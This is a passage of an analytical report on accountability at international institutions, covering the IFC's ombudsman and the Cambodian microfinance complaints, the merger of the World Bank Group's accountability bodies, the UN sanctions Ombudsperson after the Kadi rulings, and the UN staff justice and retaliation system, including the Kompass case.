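Management also argued that the CAO may not assess whether a policy is good enough. If the CAO read consumer protection into the framework merely because the text did not exclude it, it would be expanding the policy and then finding the IFC in breach of the expanded version years later. In recent updates, the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development and the Asian Development Bank had likewise limited consumer protection under these policies to product safety, though management conceded that the European Investment Bank had taken the opposite approach in 2022. Management also disputed the link between the IFC's money and the harm, arguing that no single loan could be identified as the cause because all 18 people had also borrowed from other lenders, some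 of them since 2007.

The CAO answered that borrowers are people affected by an investment in lending, and that their decisions to take the loans had led to unintended social harm. Human Rights Watch objected that, on management's reading, microfinance borrowers do not count as people affected by a microfinance project. A statement by critics, summarized in FinDev Gateway's *Joint Statement Responds to IFC Board Decisions on Cambodia Microfinance* (2026), also disputed that harm to borrowers falls outside the policy.

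On the wording alone, management has a respectable case, and the argument that the framework covers whatever it does not exclude is weak. But the cassava example supports management's case less than it wanted. The IFC's own definition of a "project" includes financial intermediaries with existing portfolios, whose business is lending, so it is odd to examine every field a loan pays for but not the loan itself. The Indigenous cases are harder still for management, because community members can lose shared land when a neighbour fails to repay a debt, even if they are not customers of any bank. Management answered that five of the seven Indigenous complainants had sold their land within the community, that the other two had since settled the resulting conflicts, and that no community had complained. That is a dispute about how much harm occurred, which the CAO was set up to investigate.

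The CAO can investigate only breaches of environmental and social policy. If, as management argued, the rules that protect borrowers belong to a separate system, borrowers have no independent body at the IFC to turn to when the IFC fails to apply those rules. They can complain to their lender, to Cambodian institutions or to IFC management, but only one of the 18 complainants had known of the lenders' own complaint channels and used them.

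### "No policy noncompliance"

The board approved management's report on 23 June 2026. In a statement that the IFC (2026) published the next day, the directors "recognized that there has been no policy noncompliance" under the Sustainability Policy. They gave no reasons. They also approved a Special Management Action Plan, under which the IFC would hire a local facilitator to help the 18 complainants seek restructured loans, later repayments or lower interest, and to guide them to existing complaint services in Cambodia. The IFC would also support a financial ombudsman for the country and better training for about 65,000 credit officers. The CAO would monitor the plan.

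For the 18 borrowers, some quick help with their debts was worth having after four years. Human Rights Watch pointed out that the plan had no commitment to compensation, debt relief or the return of land, and that it sent people back to complaint channels that both Human Rights Watch and the CAO had found ineffective. For everyone else, it mattered more that the help was voluntary. A finding of breach would have obliged management to draw up an action plan, but without that finding the IFC was choosing to help 18 people in a country with 1.47 million borrowers.

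On 25 June the CAO's director general, Janine Ferretti, resigned. Ferretti (2026) wrote in *Announcement of Resignation of CAO Director General, Janine Ferretti* that she was resigning "in the wake of" the board's action and would leave on 1 August. The directors accepted her resignation the same day in a statement on the website of the IFC (2026), and reaffirmed the importance of "a strong, independent accountability mechanism".

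The board then went further than its ruling on the 18 borrowers. On 6 July the CAO (2026) announced that the directors had told it to suspend all its cases about consumer protection in microfinance and to accept no new ones until they had discussed the policy. The announcement listed nine cases in Cambodia and one in Rwanda. The directors also told the CAO to ask 11 other complainants in Cambodia whether they would accept the same help as the first 18, without an investigation. The question of whether the framework should cover such cases was left for its next revision. Arna Hartmann, who teaches at Johns Hopkins University and has long worked with development banks on accountability, told ICIJ that such an order was "unheard of". The Bank Information Center's *Statement on the World Bank Group Board's Interference with Independent Accountability* (2026) called the board's actions a "coup"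 against the CAO.

The directors approve the IFC's policies, and the body that adopts a rule usually has some claim to say what it means. If they were sure that the framework did not protect borrowers, it made little sense to let ten more investigations run for years and end the same way. But they could have settled the policy's meaning in July 2023, when management put the question to them and no one yet knew what the CAO would find. They settled it only after reading findings that embarrassed the institution, and they did not explain their interpretation. The decision also concerned a line of business that ICIJ describes as a top priority for the Bank's leadership. Publishing an outside legal opinion with the decision would have cost little and answered much of the suspicion about it.

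The CAO's broader powers did not help it here. Its power to recommend remedies and follow up on them depends on finding a breach, so its recommendations had no basis once the board declared that no breach had occurred. The task force had noted that companies financed by the IFC have no part in governing it, whereas borrowing governments have seats on the World Bank's board. The absence of borrowers might have made it easier for the IFC's directors to side with the watchdog, but they overruled it even though no Cambodian bank sat on the board. The directors had a policy of expanding microfinance.

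Protests continued through the summer. In July, Both ENDS, a Dutch environmental organization, published a joint statement asking the board to explain itself and release its voting record. In August, Cambodian Indigenous communities and their supporters called for a reversal in CENTRAL's *Indigenous Communities, CSOs Tell World Bank* (2026). Inclusive Development International's *Joint letter to IAMnet* asked the network that links development banks' accountability mechanisms to respond. Campaigners had reason to worry beyond Cambodia, because other development banks often copy the World Bank's arrangements.

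### Three mechanisms into one

The board had already decided to replace the CAO before overruling it. On 8 June 2026 the boards of the World Bank Group voted to merge the CAO, the Inspection Panel and the Dispute Resolution Service into a single Independent Accountability Mechanism. The merger was part of a wider effort by the Group's president, Ajay Banga, to simplify the organization and bring its parts closer together.

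The boards had hired a two-member task force. The World Bank Group's *Task Force Mandate* (2026) gave it the job of helping them decide whether to integrate the mechanisms and, if so, how. The mandate included a principle of "non-regression", meaning that no change should weaken existing policies and mandates. In its March draft, the task force concluded that all three bodies were operating effectively, with the more significant limitations at the Panel and the Dispute Resolution Service. It offered three structural options. The lightest would keep the CAO, the Panel and the mediators separate but make their rules more similar, and they would share staff, meet regularly to compare cases and adopt common good practices. The most integrated would create one body for all complaints. Whatever the structure, the task force wanted a single web page for complaints, which everyone it consulted supported.

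The practical argument for a merger came from projects that mix public and private money. At the Nachtigal dam in Cameroon, three complaint bodies, two from the World Bank Group and one from the African Development Bank, had to run a joint mediation under three sets of rules. For a planned dam in Bhutan, funded by both the World Bank and the IFC, the board made a one-off arrangement that sent complaints to the Panel but applied the CAO's longer time limit. A single body might also learn faster. The task force wondered whether one could have carried lessons between the Panel's investigation of the sexual abuse of girls around the Ugandan road and the CAO's investigation of abuse allegations at Bridge schools.

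The argument against a merger rested on differences between the two kinds of work. Governments deal with the World Bank for decades, while companies come and go, often approach the IFC late in a project's life, and expect more secrecy about commercial information. Much of the IFC's money passes through banks and funds, and tracing harm through them takes specialist knowledge. The task force wanted to keep separate expertise even in a merged body. Stephanie Amoako of Accountability Counsel, a nonprofit that advises complainants, cited the finding that the existing bodies worked well and said, in the group's *World Bank weighs consolidating its three accountability mechanisms*, "Integration isn't strictly needed."

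In May, urgewald's *We Fear the Demise of Accountability at the World Bank Group* (2026), an open statement to the Bank's shareholders, urged the board to delay any decision that would fix the structure of the compliance function. The boards went ahead in June, and the public saw the task force's final report only after the vote. The World Bank Group (2026) announced that the new mechanism would handle compliance, mediation and advice, and that a vice president, also called director general, would lead it and report directly to the boards. The three old bodies would keep working under their existing mandates in the meantime, and "no active or pending cases will be affected". Four weeks later the IFC's directors suspended the ten microfinance cases. They did not strictly break the promise, because they acted on policy grounds and not because of the merger, but complainants were unlikely to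 see much difference.

The old bodies entered the transition without permanent leaders in two of the three top posts. The boards made Ibrahim Pam, the chair of the Inspection Panel, acting head of the CAO as well from 2 August, according to the CAO (2026). The World Bank (2026) announced on the same day in July that someone from its evaluation department would be acting head of the Dispute Resolution Service. These changes need not be suspicious, since the mediation chief's term had run out, but they left the CAO with a part-time acting head while its staff dealt with the board's order to drop cases.

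The terms for the permanent post are strong on paper. According to CAO's *Announcement of Recruitment Process* (2026), the boards appoint the director general, who serves one non-renewable five-year term and cannot work for the World Bank Group afterwards. Campaigners were more concerned with who would sit on the selection committee. CAO's policy had for years required civil society representatives on it, and the task force had recommended that they take part this time too. In June, Accountability Counsel (2026) and 59 other organizations asked the board to give civil society a formal role.

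On 6 November South Korea's finance ministry announced that the post had gone to Um Woo-jong, according to 박 (2026), *세계은행 부총재에 엄우종 전 ADB사무총장…두 번째 한국인 선임*, in the newspaper Busan Ilbo. Um joined the Asian Development Bank in 1993 and was its managing director general from 2021 to 2024. He knows how a development bank works, and executives will not easily put him off with excuses, but he has spent his career among the people whose work an accountability mechanism examines. The ministry welcomed the appointment as a gain for Korea's standing in international finance. Governments commonly see senior posts in treaty organizations this way, but that view is awkward for this post because its holder may have to tell those same governments that their projects broke the rules.

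The Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger* (2026) mainly criticises the boards for approving the new mechanism's structure before writing its rules. The CAO can investigate without a board vote, but the Panel cannot. Letting the new mechanism do so would considerably help people harmed by government projects, while requiring a vote would take away a protection that people harmed by companies now have, despite the boards' promises of non-regression. The boards face the same choice between the two models on recommending remedies and monitoring action plans. Daniel Bradlow, the law professor who proposed an ombudsman in 1993, told the Project that the compliance unit could be truly independent only if the board appointed it, it reported only to the board, and management had no say over its operations.

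Bradlow's conditions would not have protected the Cambodia findings, because the CAO already reported to the board, and the board set the findings aside. A rule to address this would have to establish whether directors may reject a finding and, if so, whether they must publish their reasons and who decides what a disputed policy means. It would also have to set a deadline for publishing reports, so that no board could withhold one for a year. The boards have promised to consult on the new rules. The revision of the Sustainability Framework is separate, and the nine Cambodian complaints and the Rwandan one depend on it.

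## The UN Ombudsperson for terrorism sanctions

The IFC's directors could set aside the CAO's findings on Cambodia by an ordinary board decision. The UN Security Council has made it much harder for itself to set aside such findings in one narrow field. People and organizations on its sanctions list for ISIL (the Islamic State group) and Al-Qaida can ask an independent official, the Ombudsperson, to review their case. If the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the sanctions end unless all fifteen members agree to keep them or one member takes the case to the full Council. The Council adopted this rule in 2011, after courts in the European Union had twice struck down European measures against a Saudi businessman on the list.

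### A list without an exit

The Security Council has ten elected members and five permanent ones: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each permanent member can veto a resolution. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Council can give orders that bind every member state. In October 1999 it used this power to impose sanctions on the Taliban, who were sheltering Osama bin Laden, and it later extended the sanctions to Al-Qaida and ISIL. The sanctions have since applied to more than 600 people and organizations, according to the Asser Institute's *Fifteen years of review* (2025).

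The fifteen members of the Security Council also sit on the committee that keeps the list. A government proposes a name and gives its reasons, and the committee adds the name if no member objects. On 26 March 2026, according to the United Nations' *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Adds One Entry* (2026), it added Sami Jasim Muhammad Jaata al-Jaburi. Every state then had to freeze his assets, bar him from crossing its borders and stop anyone from supplying him with weapons. The committee does not hear people before it lists them, and it can list someone no court has convicted. Because the freeze also forbids others to pay them, listed people may need official permission to draw money for rent and food.

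At first, there was no appeals body. A listed person could ask his or her own government to take up the matter, but any committee member could block removal. The UN's immunity ruled out a lawsuit against the Council. A suit against the government that had frozen the money was also unlikely to succeed, because duties under the UN Charter take precedence over those under any other treaty, and the government could argue that it had no choice. In December 2006 the Council set up a Focal Point in the Secretariat, the UN's permanent staff, to receive removal requests directly, but it passed them on to governments without assessing them.

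### Kadi's lawsuits

The committee listed Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, in October 2001. The EU carried out the Council's sanctions through its own regulations, which apply directly in every member state, so his European assets were frozen. Kadi denied supporting terrorism. He could not sue the Security Council, so he sued the EU institutions that had copied his name from the UN list.

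The EU's lower court, then called the Court of First Instance, dismissed his case in September 2005. It reasoned that the EU had no discretion over the names, so a ruling on the regulation would amount to a ruling on the Security Council's resolution. The judges thought they could review such a resolution only against *jus cogens*, the few rules that no state may set aside, such as the ban on torture. They found no breach of these rules.

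In September 2008 the European Court of Justice reversed that decision. It reasoned that it was reviewing an EU regulation, and that every EU act must respect fundamental rights, even one that carries out a UN order. Nobody had told Kadi what the evidence against him was, so he could not defend himself, and no court could check whether the freeze was justified. The court annulled the regulation as it applied to him, but left it in force for up to three months so that the EU could correct the fault.

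The European Commission sent Kadi the committee's short summary of reasons, invited his comments and listed him again in November. He sued again, and in September 2010 the lower court, by then renamed the General Court, annulled the new measure too. The Ombudsperson's office existed by then, but the judges decided that it did not make up for the lack of a court at the UN. The Security Council still had no independent body to rule on challenges, removal still required the agreement of the whole committee, and the state that had proposed a name still controlled what evidence the listed person could see.

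The Court of Justice rejected the final appeals in July 2013. It required EU authorities to support at least one reason for a listing with evidence if the person challenged it, and they had produced none in Kadi's case. The ruling made little practical difference to him, because the committee had taken him off the list in October 2012 after he petitioned the Ombudsperson.

These judgments did not bind the Security Council, but they meant that EU governments, including two permanent members of the Council, could not enforce the list as the Charter required without breaking EU law. Anyone else on the list with money in Europe could bring the same suit.

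In December 2009, fifteen months after the Court of Justice's first judgment, the Council created the Ombudsperson through resolution 1904. Lang (2021), in *Non Judicial Adjudication in International Law*, writes that it did so "grudgingly" in response to *Kadi*. When Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, was chosen as the first Ombudsperson, the list had about 500 names and had been criticized as unfair for years, according to The National's *UN appoints arbiter for blameless caught on anti-terror watch list*. At first Prost could only present the arguments to the committee, which still had to agree unanimously on any removal. In June 2011, nine months after the General Court's judgment, resolution 1989 let her make recommendations and reversed the voting rule.

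### From petition to decision

A petitioner writes to the Ombudsperson to explain why the listing is no longer justified or never was. Petitioners don't need a lawyer, though 64 of the first 112 had one. Someone whose earlier request failed must provide relevant new information to be heard again.

The Ombudsperson then has four months, extendable to six, to gather information from committee members, the state that proposed the listing (the designating state), the petitioner's states of nationality and residence, and any other government likely to have relevant information. A team of UN sanctions experts also contributes. The Ombudsperson can shorten this phase if no designating state objects to removal.

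The dialogue period then lasts two months and can be extended to four. The Ombudsperson puts the allegations to the petitioner, normally in person in the petitioner's country, and often meets local officials on the same trip. A face-to-face interview helps the Ombudsperson judge the petitioner's credibility and whether a former member of a group has really left it.

The Ombudsperson then writes a "comprehensive report" on whether there is enough information today to provide a reasonable and credible basis for the listing. This standard is much lower than proof in a criminal trial, but it concerns the present, so a person whom the committee had good reason to list in 2003 can come off the list after breaking with the group. Richard Malanjum, a former Chief Justice of Malaysia who became Ombudsperson in 2022, discussed the test in his office's *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (September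 2024). He did not treat a criminal conviction as conclusive, and looked afresh at the evidence behind it together with the petitioner's answers. He did not rule on whether the original listing had been right.

Once the report has been translated into the UN's six official languages, the Ombudsperson presents it to the committee. If the Ombudsperson recommends keeping the listing, the sanctions continue. If the Ombudsperson recommends removing the name, the sanctions end sixty days after the committee finishes considering the report, unless all fifteen members agree within that time to keep them. As the Asser Institute explains, this "reverse consensus" means that one member's support is enough for removal.

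The one exception to the rule is that any member of a divided committee can ask for the case to go to the Security Council, and the sanctions stay in force in the meantime. The Council votes under its ordinary rules, so a permanent member could probably still keep a name on the list with its veto. But it would have to do so publicly, while in the committee it can object in private.

The Office's reports from 2021 to 2025 give the dates of six recent cases:

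| Petition | Sent to committee | Report presented | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khalifa al-Subaiy | 28 Sept 2020 | 7 July 2021 | 6 Sept 2021 | Removed |
| Case 106 | 26 May 2023 | 5 July 2024 | 5 July 2024 | Kept |
| Yassine Chekkouri | 23 June 2023 | 21 June 2024 | 23 Aug 2024 | Removed |
| Case 108 | 21 Sept 2023 | 7 Oct 2024 | 7 Oct 2024 | Kept |
| Lionel Dumont | 28 Dec 2023 | 23 Dec 2024 | 21 Feb 2025 | Removed |
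| Case 111 | 12 Feb 2024 | 7 March 2025 | 7 March 2025 | Kept |

Each case took between eleven and fourteen months. The committee refused three petitioners on the day it heard the report, while the three successful ones waited another sixty to sixty-three days. It looks as though the committee let the deadline pass instead of voting to remove them, which is easier for a government that would rather not be seen supporting a suspected terrorist.

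### Results

Of the 100 petitions completed by 28 March 2024, the committee had granted 70 and refused 30, according to the UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (2024). A year later, it had granted 72 and refused 33, as Malanjum wrote in the office's *Rapport du Bureau du Médiateur* (2025). By then, successful petitions had taken 67 people and 28 organizations off the list. The United Nations' *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry* (2025) announced another removal in June 2025, bringing the number of granted petitions to at least 73.

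The committee is not known to have overturned a recommendation to remove a name, and no member is known to have referred one to the Council. The comprehensive reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot use them to check this. But a Council vote would be public, and a petitioner refused by the committee against the Ombudsperson's advice would have good reason to complain.

The overall success rate was 69 percent, but it fell over time. The committee had granted 65 of 88 petitions by December 2021, but granted only 7 of 17 from then until March 2025. Seventeen cases are too few to prove much. People with strong cases may have applied early, and Malanjum noted that more people were now petitioning for a second time. If recommendations for removal were still taking effect, the fall reflects the Ombudsperson's assessments of the cases rather than resistance by the committee.

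The more serious limit is that few people apply. The Office accepted 112 petitions in its first fifteen years, and only one between March 2024 and March 2025. Malanjum thought many listed people, particularly in South-East Asia, did not know the procedure existed. He proposed that every new listing go to the Ombudsperson automatically after a set period, but the Council did not adopt this.

Governments that want a name off the list for diplomatic reasons can seek a Security Council resolution, which is quicker. The Council removed Syria's interim president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, and his interior minister this way in November 2025, according to Security Council Report's *Briefing from the Chairs of the Counter-Terrorism-Related Committees* (2025).

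### Secret evidence and silent governments

The Ombudsperson cannot compel anyone to produce evidence. Much of the evidence is classified, so the Office negotiates arrangements under which governments agree to show it to the Ombudsperson. By March 2025 the Office had 22 such arrangements. At the end of 2021 it had arrangements with France, the United Kingdom and the United States, but not with Russia or China. Syria was the only Arab state that had agreed to one, and only on an ad hoc basis.

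Many governments do not answer the Ombudsperson. In March 2024, when six petitions were pending, 18 states had yet to reply. Others said whether they thought the name should stay on the list but gave no reasons. Malanjum complained that designating states often took a "hands-off" approach to listings they had requested. In his view, their silence could not count against the petitioner and might mean nothing justified the listing. Together with reverse consensus, this view gives governments a motive to cooperate, because a state that withholds its evidence risks losing the listing.

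The evidence the Ombudsperson does receive can be very poor. Daniel Kipfer Fasciati, a Swiss judge and Malanjum's predecessor, gave several examples in his last *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (2021). One listing rested entirely on intelligence. The petitioner's home country had investigated important parts of the allegations without confirming them, but other governments kept repeating them. The intelligence even attributed a government's military training camp to Al-Qaida. Kipfer Fasciati could not tell whether several intelligence services had each reached the same conclusion or had all repeated one source. In a second case, he found that at least some of the original information came from torture. In a third, officials told him that a petitioner was in his home country supporting Al-Qaida, but the man had left four years earlier and had asylum abroad.

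Kipfer Fasciati called his means "insufficient" to resolve such matters authoritatively. He also could not insist on meeting petitioners. One government refused to let him meet a petitioner in person, although the Council's resolution called for it, so they spoke by video call.

Petitioners see only some of the evidence. In 2021 the committee agreed to send one of them a redacted copy of the Ombudsperson's report instead of a summary, and in June 2024 the Council made this the rule. The copy arrives after the decision, so it is useful mainly for petitioning again. Until the decision, petitioners depend on what the Ombudsperson is allowed to disclose during the dialogue.

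### A judge on a consultant's contract

Every Ombudsperson has complained that the office is not properly independent. The Ombudsperson is a consultant, not a UN staff member or a separate UN official, and has no power to approve expenses or formally manage the people who work for the office. The Secretariat division that runs the office also serves the committee whose decisions the Ombudsperson reviews. Malanjum also had trouble at borders, because consultants cannot have the UN travel document that his staff used and many countries did not recognize the certificate he carried instead. The Secretariat responded by giving him a second certificate confirming that he worked there.

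The UN's cash shortage made matters worse. Malanjum reported in 2025 that he had cancelled an interview with a petitioner and a character witness because the UN had no money for the trip. The committee granted two extra months and he went later, with the petitioner's consent. His contract had also become less certain, because it depended on budget approval and the UN could not guarantee funding for longer periods.

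Vacancies do more damage because there is no deputy, so pending cases stop. After the second Ombudsperson left in 2017, the post was empty for almost a year. Kipfer Fasciati tried to prevent a repeat by giving more than six months' notice in June 2021. He suggested that the office's legal officer, who already worked on the cases, could stand in, but some committee members refused. He left in December without a successor. Malanjum was appointed in January 2022, according to European Sanctions' *New UN ISIL & Al-Qaida sanctions Ombudsperson appointed* (2022). In March 2025 Malanjum resigned, effective 1 October. Neither he nor Kipfer Fasciati gave reasons for leaving in his report to the Council.

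The Council has responded mostly by repeatedly asking the Secretariat to strengthen the office. Since 2016 the Secretariat has made informal changes. For instance, the office's staff work only on its business, and the Ombudsperson takes part in hiring them. Malanjum acknowledged the improvement but pointed out that it depended on the goodwill of the officials then in charge. He wanted the Council to make the Ombudsperson a UN official outside the Secretariat, with authority over staff. He expected this to cost very little. Committee members had failed to agree on the same proposal in 2016, and the Council left it out again when it renewed the mandate for three years in June 2024.

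In their reports from 2021 to 2025, the Ombudspersons did not accuse the Secretariat of interfering in a case, and Malanjum was mainly worried about appearances. He was blunter with governments, reminding them in September 2024 not to try to "influence or coax" the Ombudsperson towards a particular outcome. Lang concludes in *Alternatives to Adjudication in International Law* that the design falls short of what adjudication requires. The sixty days do not start until the committee has considered the report, so the process also depends on how well the committee is working. According to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), the Council's sanctions committees worked only at a minimal level in the first half of 2026 because members could not agree on how to share them out.

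### How much the courts did

The courts are mostly responsible for the creation of the review and for its decision rule. Human rights advocates and a group of like-minded governments had also pressed for fairer procedures, but before the 2008 judgment they had obtained only the Focal Point. The Council's reforms also match the General Court's 2010 objections fairly well. The Council dealt with the consensus rule within nine months and improved disclosure slowly and in part, but it has still not created a separate, independent body.

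Litigation also remains a threat now that Kadi's own case is over, because the 2013 judgment left EU courts free to keep reviewing listings. When Kipfer Fasciati was about to leave with no successor in sight, a petitioner's lawyer told him he was considering a "Kadi-style" suit if the vacancy delayed the client's case.

The court rulings explain less about how well the procedure has worked since. No judge ordered the committee to follow the Ombudsperson's advice, and any committee member could have sent a recommendation to the Security Council. Under reverse consensus, reluctant governments did not have to vote for a removal. The first four Ombudspersons had all been judges, and the quality of the reports probably helped too.

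The UN's other sanctions lists lack this combination. People on them can apply for removal only through the Focal Point, and have no independent reviewer whose recommendation takes effect by default. The United Nations' *Security Council Bolsters Mandate of Focal Point for Delisting* (2024) describes a resolution that strengthened the Focal Point and told the other committees to revise their guidelines, but did not extend the Ombudsperson's mandate to them. In *Al-Dulimi* (2016), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Switzerland had violated the right to a fair hearing of a man on the Council's Iraq list, because Swiss judges had let the confiscation of his assets proceed without checking whether the listing was arbitrary. The Council still did not give people on the Iraq list an Ombudsperson. It may have treated the Al-Qaida list differently because that list had hundreds of private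 individuals on it, many of whom could have gone to court as Kadi did, and the European governments on the Council could not expect to keep enforcing it if they did.

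## Ombudsmen, ethics offices and tribunals for UN staff

UN employees depend on internal remedies as much as people on a sanctions list do. Staff whom the UN dismisses unfairly or allows a manager to harass cannot sue it in a labour court in New York, Geneva or Nairobi, because its immunity covers employment disputes. In *Waite and Kennedy*, the European Court of Human Rights accepted a similar bar on suing the European Space Agency, partly because the agency had its own Appeals Board.

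These staff channels also matter to outsiders. Employees read the files, visit the projects and sit in the meetings, so they are often the first to learn of fraud, abuse or a hidden danger. A governing board will hear about such problems late or never if reporting them ends careers.

### Where staff can go

UN staff can take workplace problems to an ombudsman, who handles them informally and in confidence. (The sanctions Ombudsperson has an unrelated job.) The Office of the Ombudsman for UNDP, UNFPA, UNICEF, UNOPS and UN-Women serves 58,000 people. According to *Sustaining Trust through Transitions*, its annual report for 2025, its staff explain the rules, go through a visitor's options, coach people for difficult conversations, carry messages between colleagues who will not meet, and mediate. They do not decide who is right or rule on whether a decision was lawful, though some visitors in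 2025 wanted such a ruling. The office's strongest tool is a mediated agreement, because the UN Dispute Tribunal can enforce one between a staff member and the organization.

The UN Ethics Office advises on conflicts of interest, gifts and outside jobs, and it handles claims of retaliation. Under the procedure described in its *Activities of the Ethics Office* (2026), reporting misconduct or cooperating with an authorized audit or investigation counts as a "protected activity". When an employee claims to have suffered for it, the office has 30 days from receiving all the relevant information to review whether there was a protected activity and whether, on a first look, it contributed to the harm. If so, investigators take over and the burden of proof shifts to management, which must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing anyway and did not mean to punish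 anyone. The Ethics Office weighs the investigators' findings, and if it concludes that there was retaliation, it recommends a correction and refers the matter to the head of human resources for possible discipline. According to the staff magazine UN Today, employees who expect retaliation can also tell the head of their department in writing that they have made a report, which obliges the department to monitor their situation.

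The Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS), which the General Assembly created in 1994, conducts investigations and also audits and evaluates UN programmes. OIOS (2026) describes itself as "operationally independent" and as assisting the Secretary-General with oversight. Its independence can conflict with that assisting role when a complaint concerns senior officials. OIOS can establish that someone broke the rules, but it cannot punish them. For 2026 it expected to open about 569 investigations, according to the Independent Audit Advisory Committee's *Internal oversight* (2025). The regular budget was to pay for 131 of these, and OIOS expected to finish 96 of them.

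Only the tribunals can issue binding rulings. In 2007 the General Assembly designed a two-level system, made up of the Dispute Tribunal and the Appeals Tribunal, which began work on 1 July 2009, according to the United Nations' *Sixth Committee (Legal)* page on the administration of justice. The Assembly appoints the judges for seven years on the recommendation of an Internal Justice Council. Before suing, an employee must usually ask management to review its own decision. Either side can appeal the Dispute Tribunal's judgment to the Appeals Tribunal, whose decision is final.

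An employee who wins a case at the UN Dispute Tribunal may still not get the job back. When the judges cancel a dismissal or a decision about an appointment or promotion, the tribunal's statute requires them to set a sum that the UN can pay instead of complying. Compensation does not normally exceed two years' net base pay. The statute also limits the tribunal to decisions that affect an employee's own terms of employment, so a staff member cannot sue merely because he or she learns that a contractor is stealing.

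Consultants, contractors and UN Volunteers cannot use the tribunals. Under contract terms that took effect on 1 August 2026, consultants and individual contractors can take disputes to arbitration. The Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague is to administer these cases (PCA, *The PCA will act as Registry and Appointing Authority*, 2026).

### Fourteen findings of retaliation

The Ethics Office received 284 enquiries about retaliation in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2021. Most were requests for advice. The office completed 49 preliminary reviews, found no prima facie case in 39 of them and sent 10 to OIOS. It also received 10 finished investigations that year, some of them into older cases, and found retaliation in five. From 2021 to 2025, the office completed 223 preliminary reviews and reached 14 findings of retaliation, with some investigations still open.

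It is unclear from the figures how many of the failed claims were true but hard to prove. Supervisors who want to punish someone seldom put the reason in writing, which is why the burden of proof shifts to management, but only after the preliminary review, when most claimants have already lost. For example, Emma Reilly of the UN human rights office filed a misconduct complaint against a former deputy high commissioner in September 2019, and the office transferred her the next month. The Ethics Office accepted that the complaint was a protected activity but found no prima facie link to the transfer, according to the United Nations Appeals Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2025-UNAT-1560* (2025).

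An unsuccessful claimant can ask another member of the Ethics Panel, which brings together the heads of the UN's ethics offices, to review the decision. The panel's chair, who reviews cases from the agencies, overturned four of ten decisions in 2025 and one of nine in 2024. But in 2014 the Appeals Tribunal held that staff could not challenge the Ethics Office's conclusions in court, because they were only recommendations. The case concerned James Wasserstrom, who had reported suspected corruption in Kosovo.

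### The Kompass case

In the spring of 2014 a UN human rights officer in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, interviewed boys living in a camp for displaced people by the airport. They described sexual abuse by soldiers in exchange for food. Most of the accused were French and belonged to Operation Sangaris, a force authorized by the Security Council but commanded by France. The UN therefore could not discipline them, though French prosecutors could charge them.

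In July 2014 Anders Kompass, the Swedish director of field operations at the UN human rights office in Geneva, gave French diplomats the interview report with the children's names still in it, and France opened a criminal inquiry. His superiors asked him to resign in March 2015, and he refused. In April the UN suspended him on full pay while OIOS investigated whether he had leaked confidential information. Officials argued that disclosing the names could have put the boys in danger. This was a legitimate worry, but it did not explain why the UN had done so little to protect the boys in the nine months since he shared the report.

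Kompass went to the Dispute Tribunal, which can suspend a decision while management reviews it. On 5 May a judge found his suspension prima facie unlawful and ordered the UN to lift it. The ruling took less than three weeks and is the best argument for having a court with binding powers. But the order dealt only with his suspension, and the investigation of his conduct went on.

By then the story was in the newspapers, and Ban Ki-moon, the Secretary-General, appointed an independent panel under Marie Deschamps, a former judge of Canada's Supreme Court. Its report, *Taking Action on Sexual Exploitation and Abuse by Peacekeepers*, came out in December 2015. The panel described a "gross institutional failure" in which the allegations went "from desk to desk, inbox to inbox", nobody took responsibility and the boys' welfare was an afterthought. It concluded that three officials had abused their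 authority: the head of the UN mission in the country, the head of the mission's human rights section and the head of OIOS, who had opened the investigation of Kompass. It also criticized Ban's chief of staff for bringing the heads of OIOS and the Ethics Office, both of which were supposed to be independent of management, into a meeting about the case with Kompass's boss, the High Commissioner for Human Rights.

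OIOS cleared Kompass in January 2016. He resigned that June, complaining that the officials who had abused their authority faced no consequences and that the UN's leaders had expressed no regret. In 2018 French judges closed the criminal case against the soldiers without a trial.

The confidential channels did not help him much. An ombudsman could not have ordered anyone to protect the boys. The retaliation policy mainly covered reports made inside the UN, and outside disclosures only under narrow conditions. OIOS, where he might have reported his superiors, was investigating him. The tribunal did protect him, but only the publicity led to an inquiry into how the UN had failed the children. Safety staff at an AI consortium who wanted to warn a national regulator could end up in the same position.

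### The 2025 review of ombudsmen

*Review of the Ombudsman and Mediation function in the United Nations system* (Roscher, 2025) is the first review of ombudsmen since 2015 by the Joint Inspection Unit, an oversight body for the whole UN system. It covers 28 organizations. The inspector sent them a questionnaire and interviewed 177 people from 22 of them.

The Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and UNRWA had set up ombudsman offices, bringing the total to ten. More staff knew about the service, and all ten offices had begun serving consultants and other non-staff workers. Two agencies in Geneva planned to share an ombudsman from 2026.

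The organizations said they had carried out 92 percent of the recommendations they had accepted in 2015, but Roscher found several of them only partly in place. Most organizations still had no ombudsman where their field staff worked. The IAEA, with a workforce of 3,160, had no ombudsman and used a unit in its human resources department instead. Roscher expressed "serious concerns" because the unit was not independent and its staff might have to disclose what people had told them if a case went to a tribunal.

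The largest gaps concerned independence. In every organization, the executive head appoints and can dismiss the ombudsman. Staff representatives help select the ombudsman in nine organizations but have a formal say over dismissal in only three. ICAO and UNRWA set no term limit and allow a former ombudsman to take another job in the organization. FAO, ICAO, the International Labour Organization (ILO) and the World Health Organization (WHO) split the ombudsman's term into several contracts after a probation period. An ombudsman on such terms may hesitate to tell the executive head that a deputy is at fault. The World Bank's Inspection Panel avoids this problem by limiting members to a single five-year term and banning them for life from working for the Bank Group afterwards.

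Five of the eleven ombudsman or mediation services that Roscher examined had only one ombudsman in 2023. Only five of the ten stand-alone offices presented their annual reports to a governing body, and few organizations published a response from management.

Roscher also argued that ombudsmen save money by keeping disputes out of court. In 2023 the ombudsman serving the UN Secretariat received 2,014 requests, while the Dispute Tribunal received 198 cases and the Appeals Tribunal 116. Each Dispute Tribunal case costs the organization a flat fee of $14,153, not counting lawyers' and witnesses' time. The savings are plausible, but the comparison doesn't prove them, because many visitors bring complaints that no tribunal would hear, such as having a rude supervisor, and others might never have sued.

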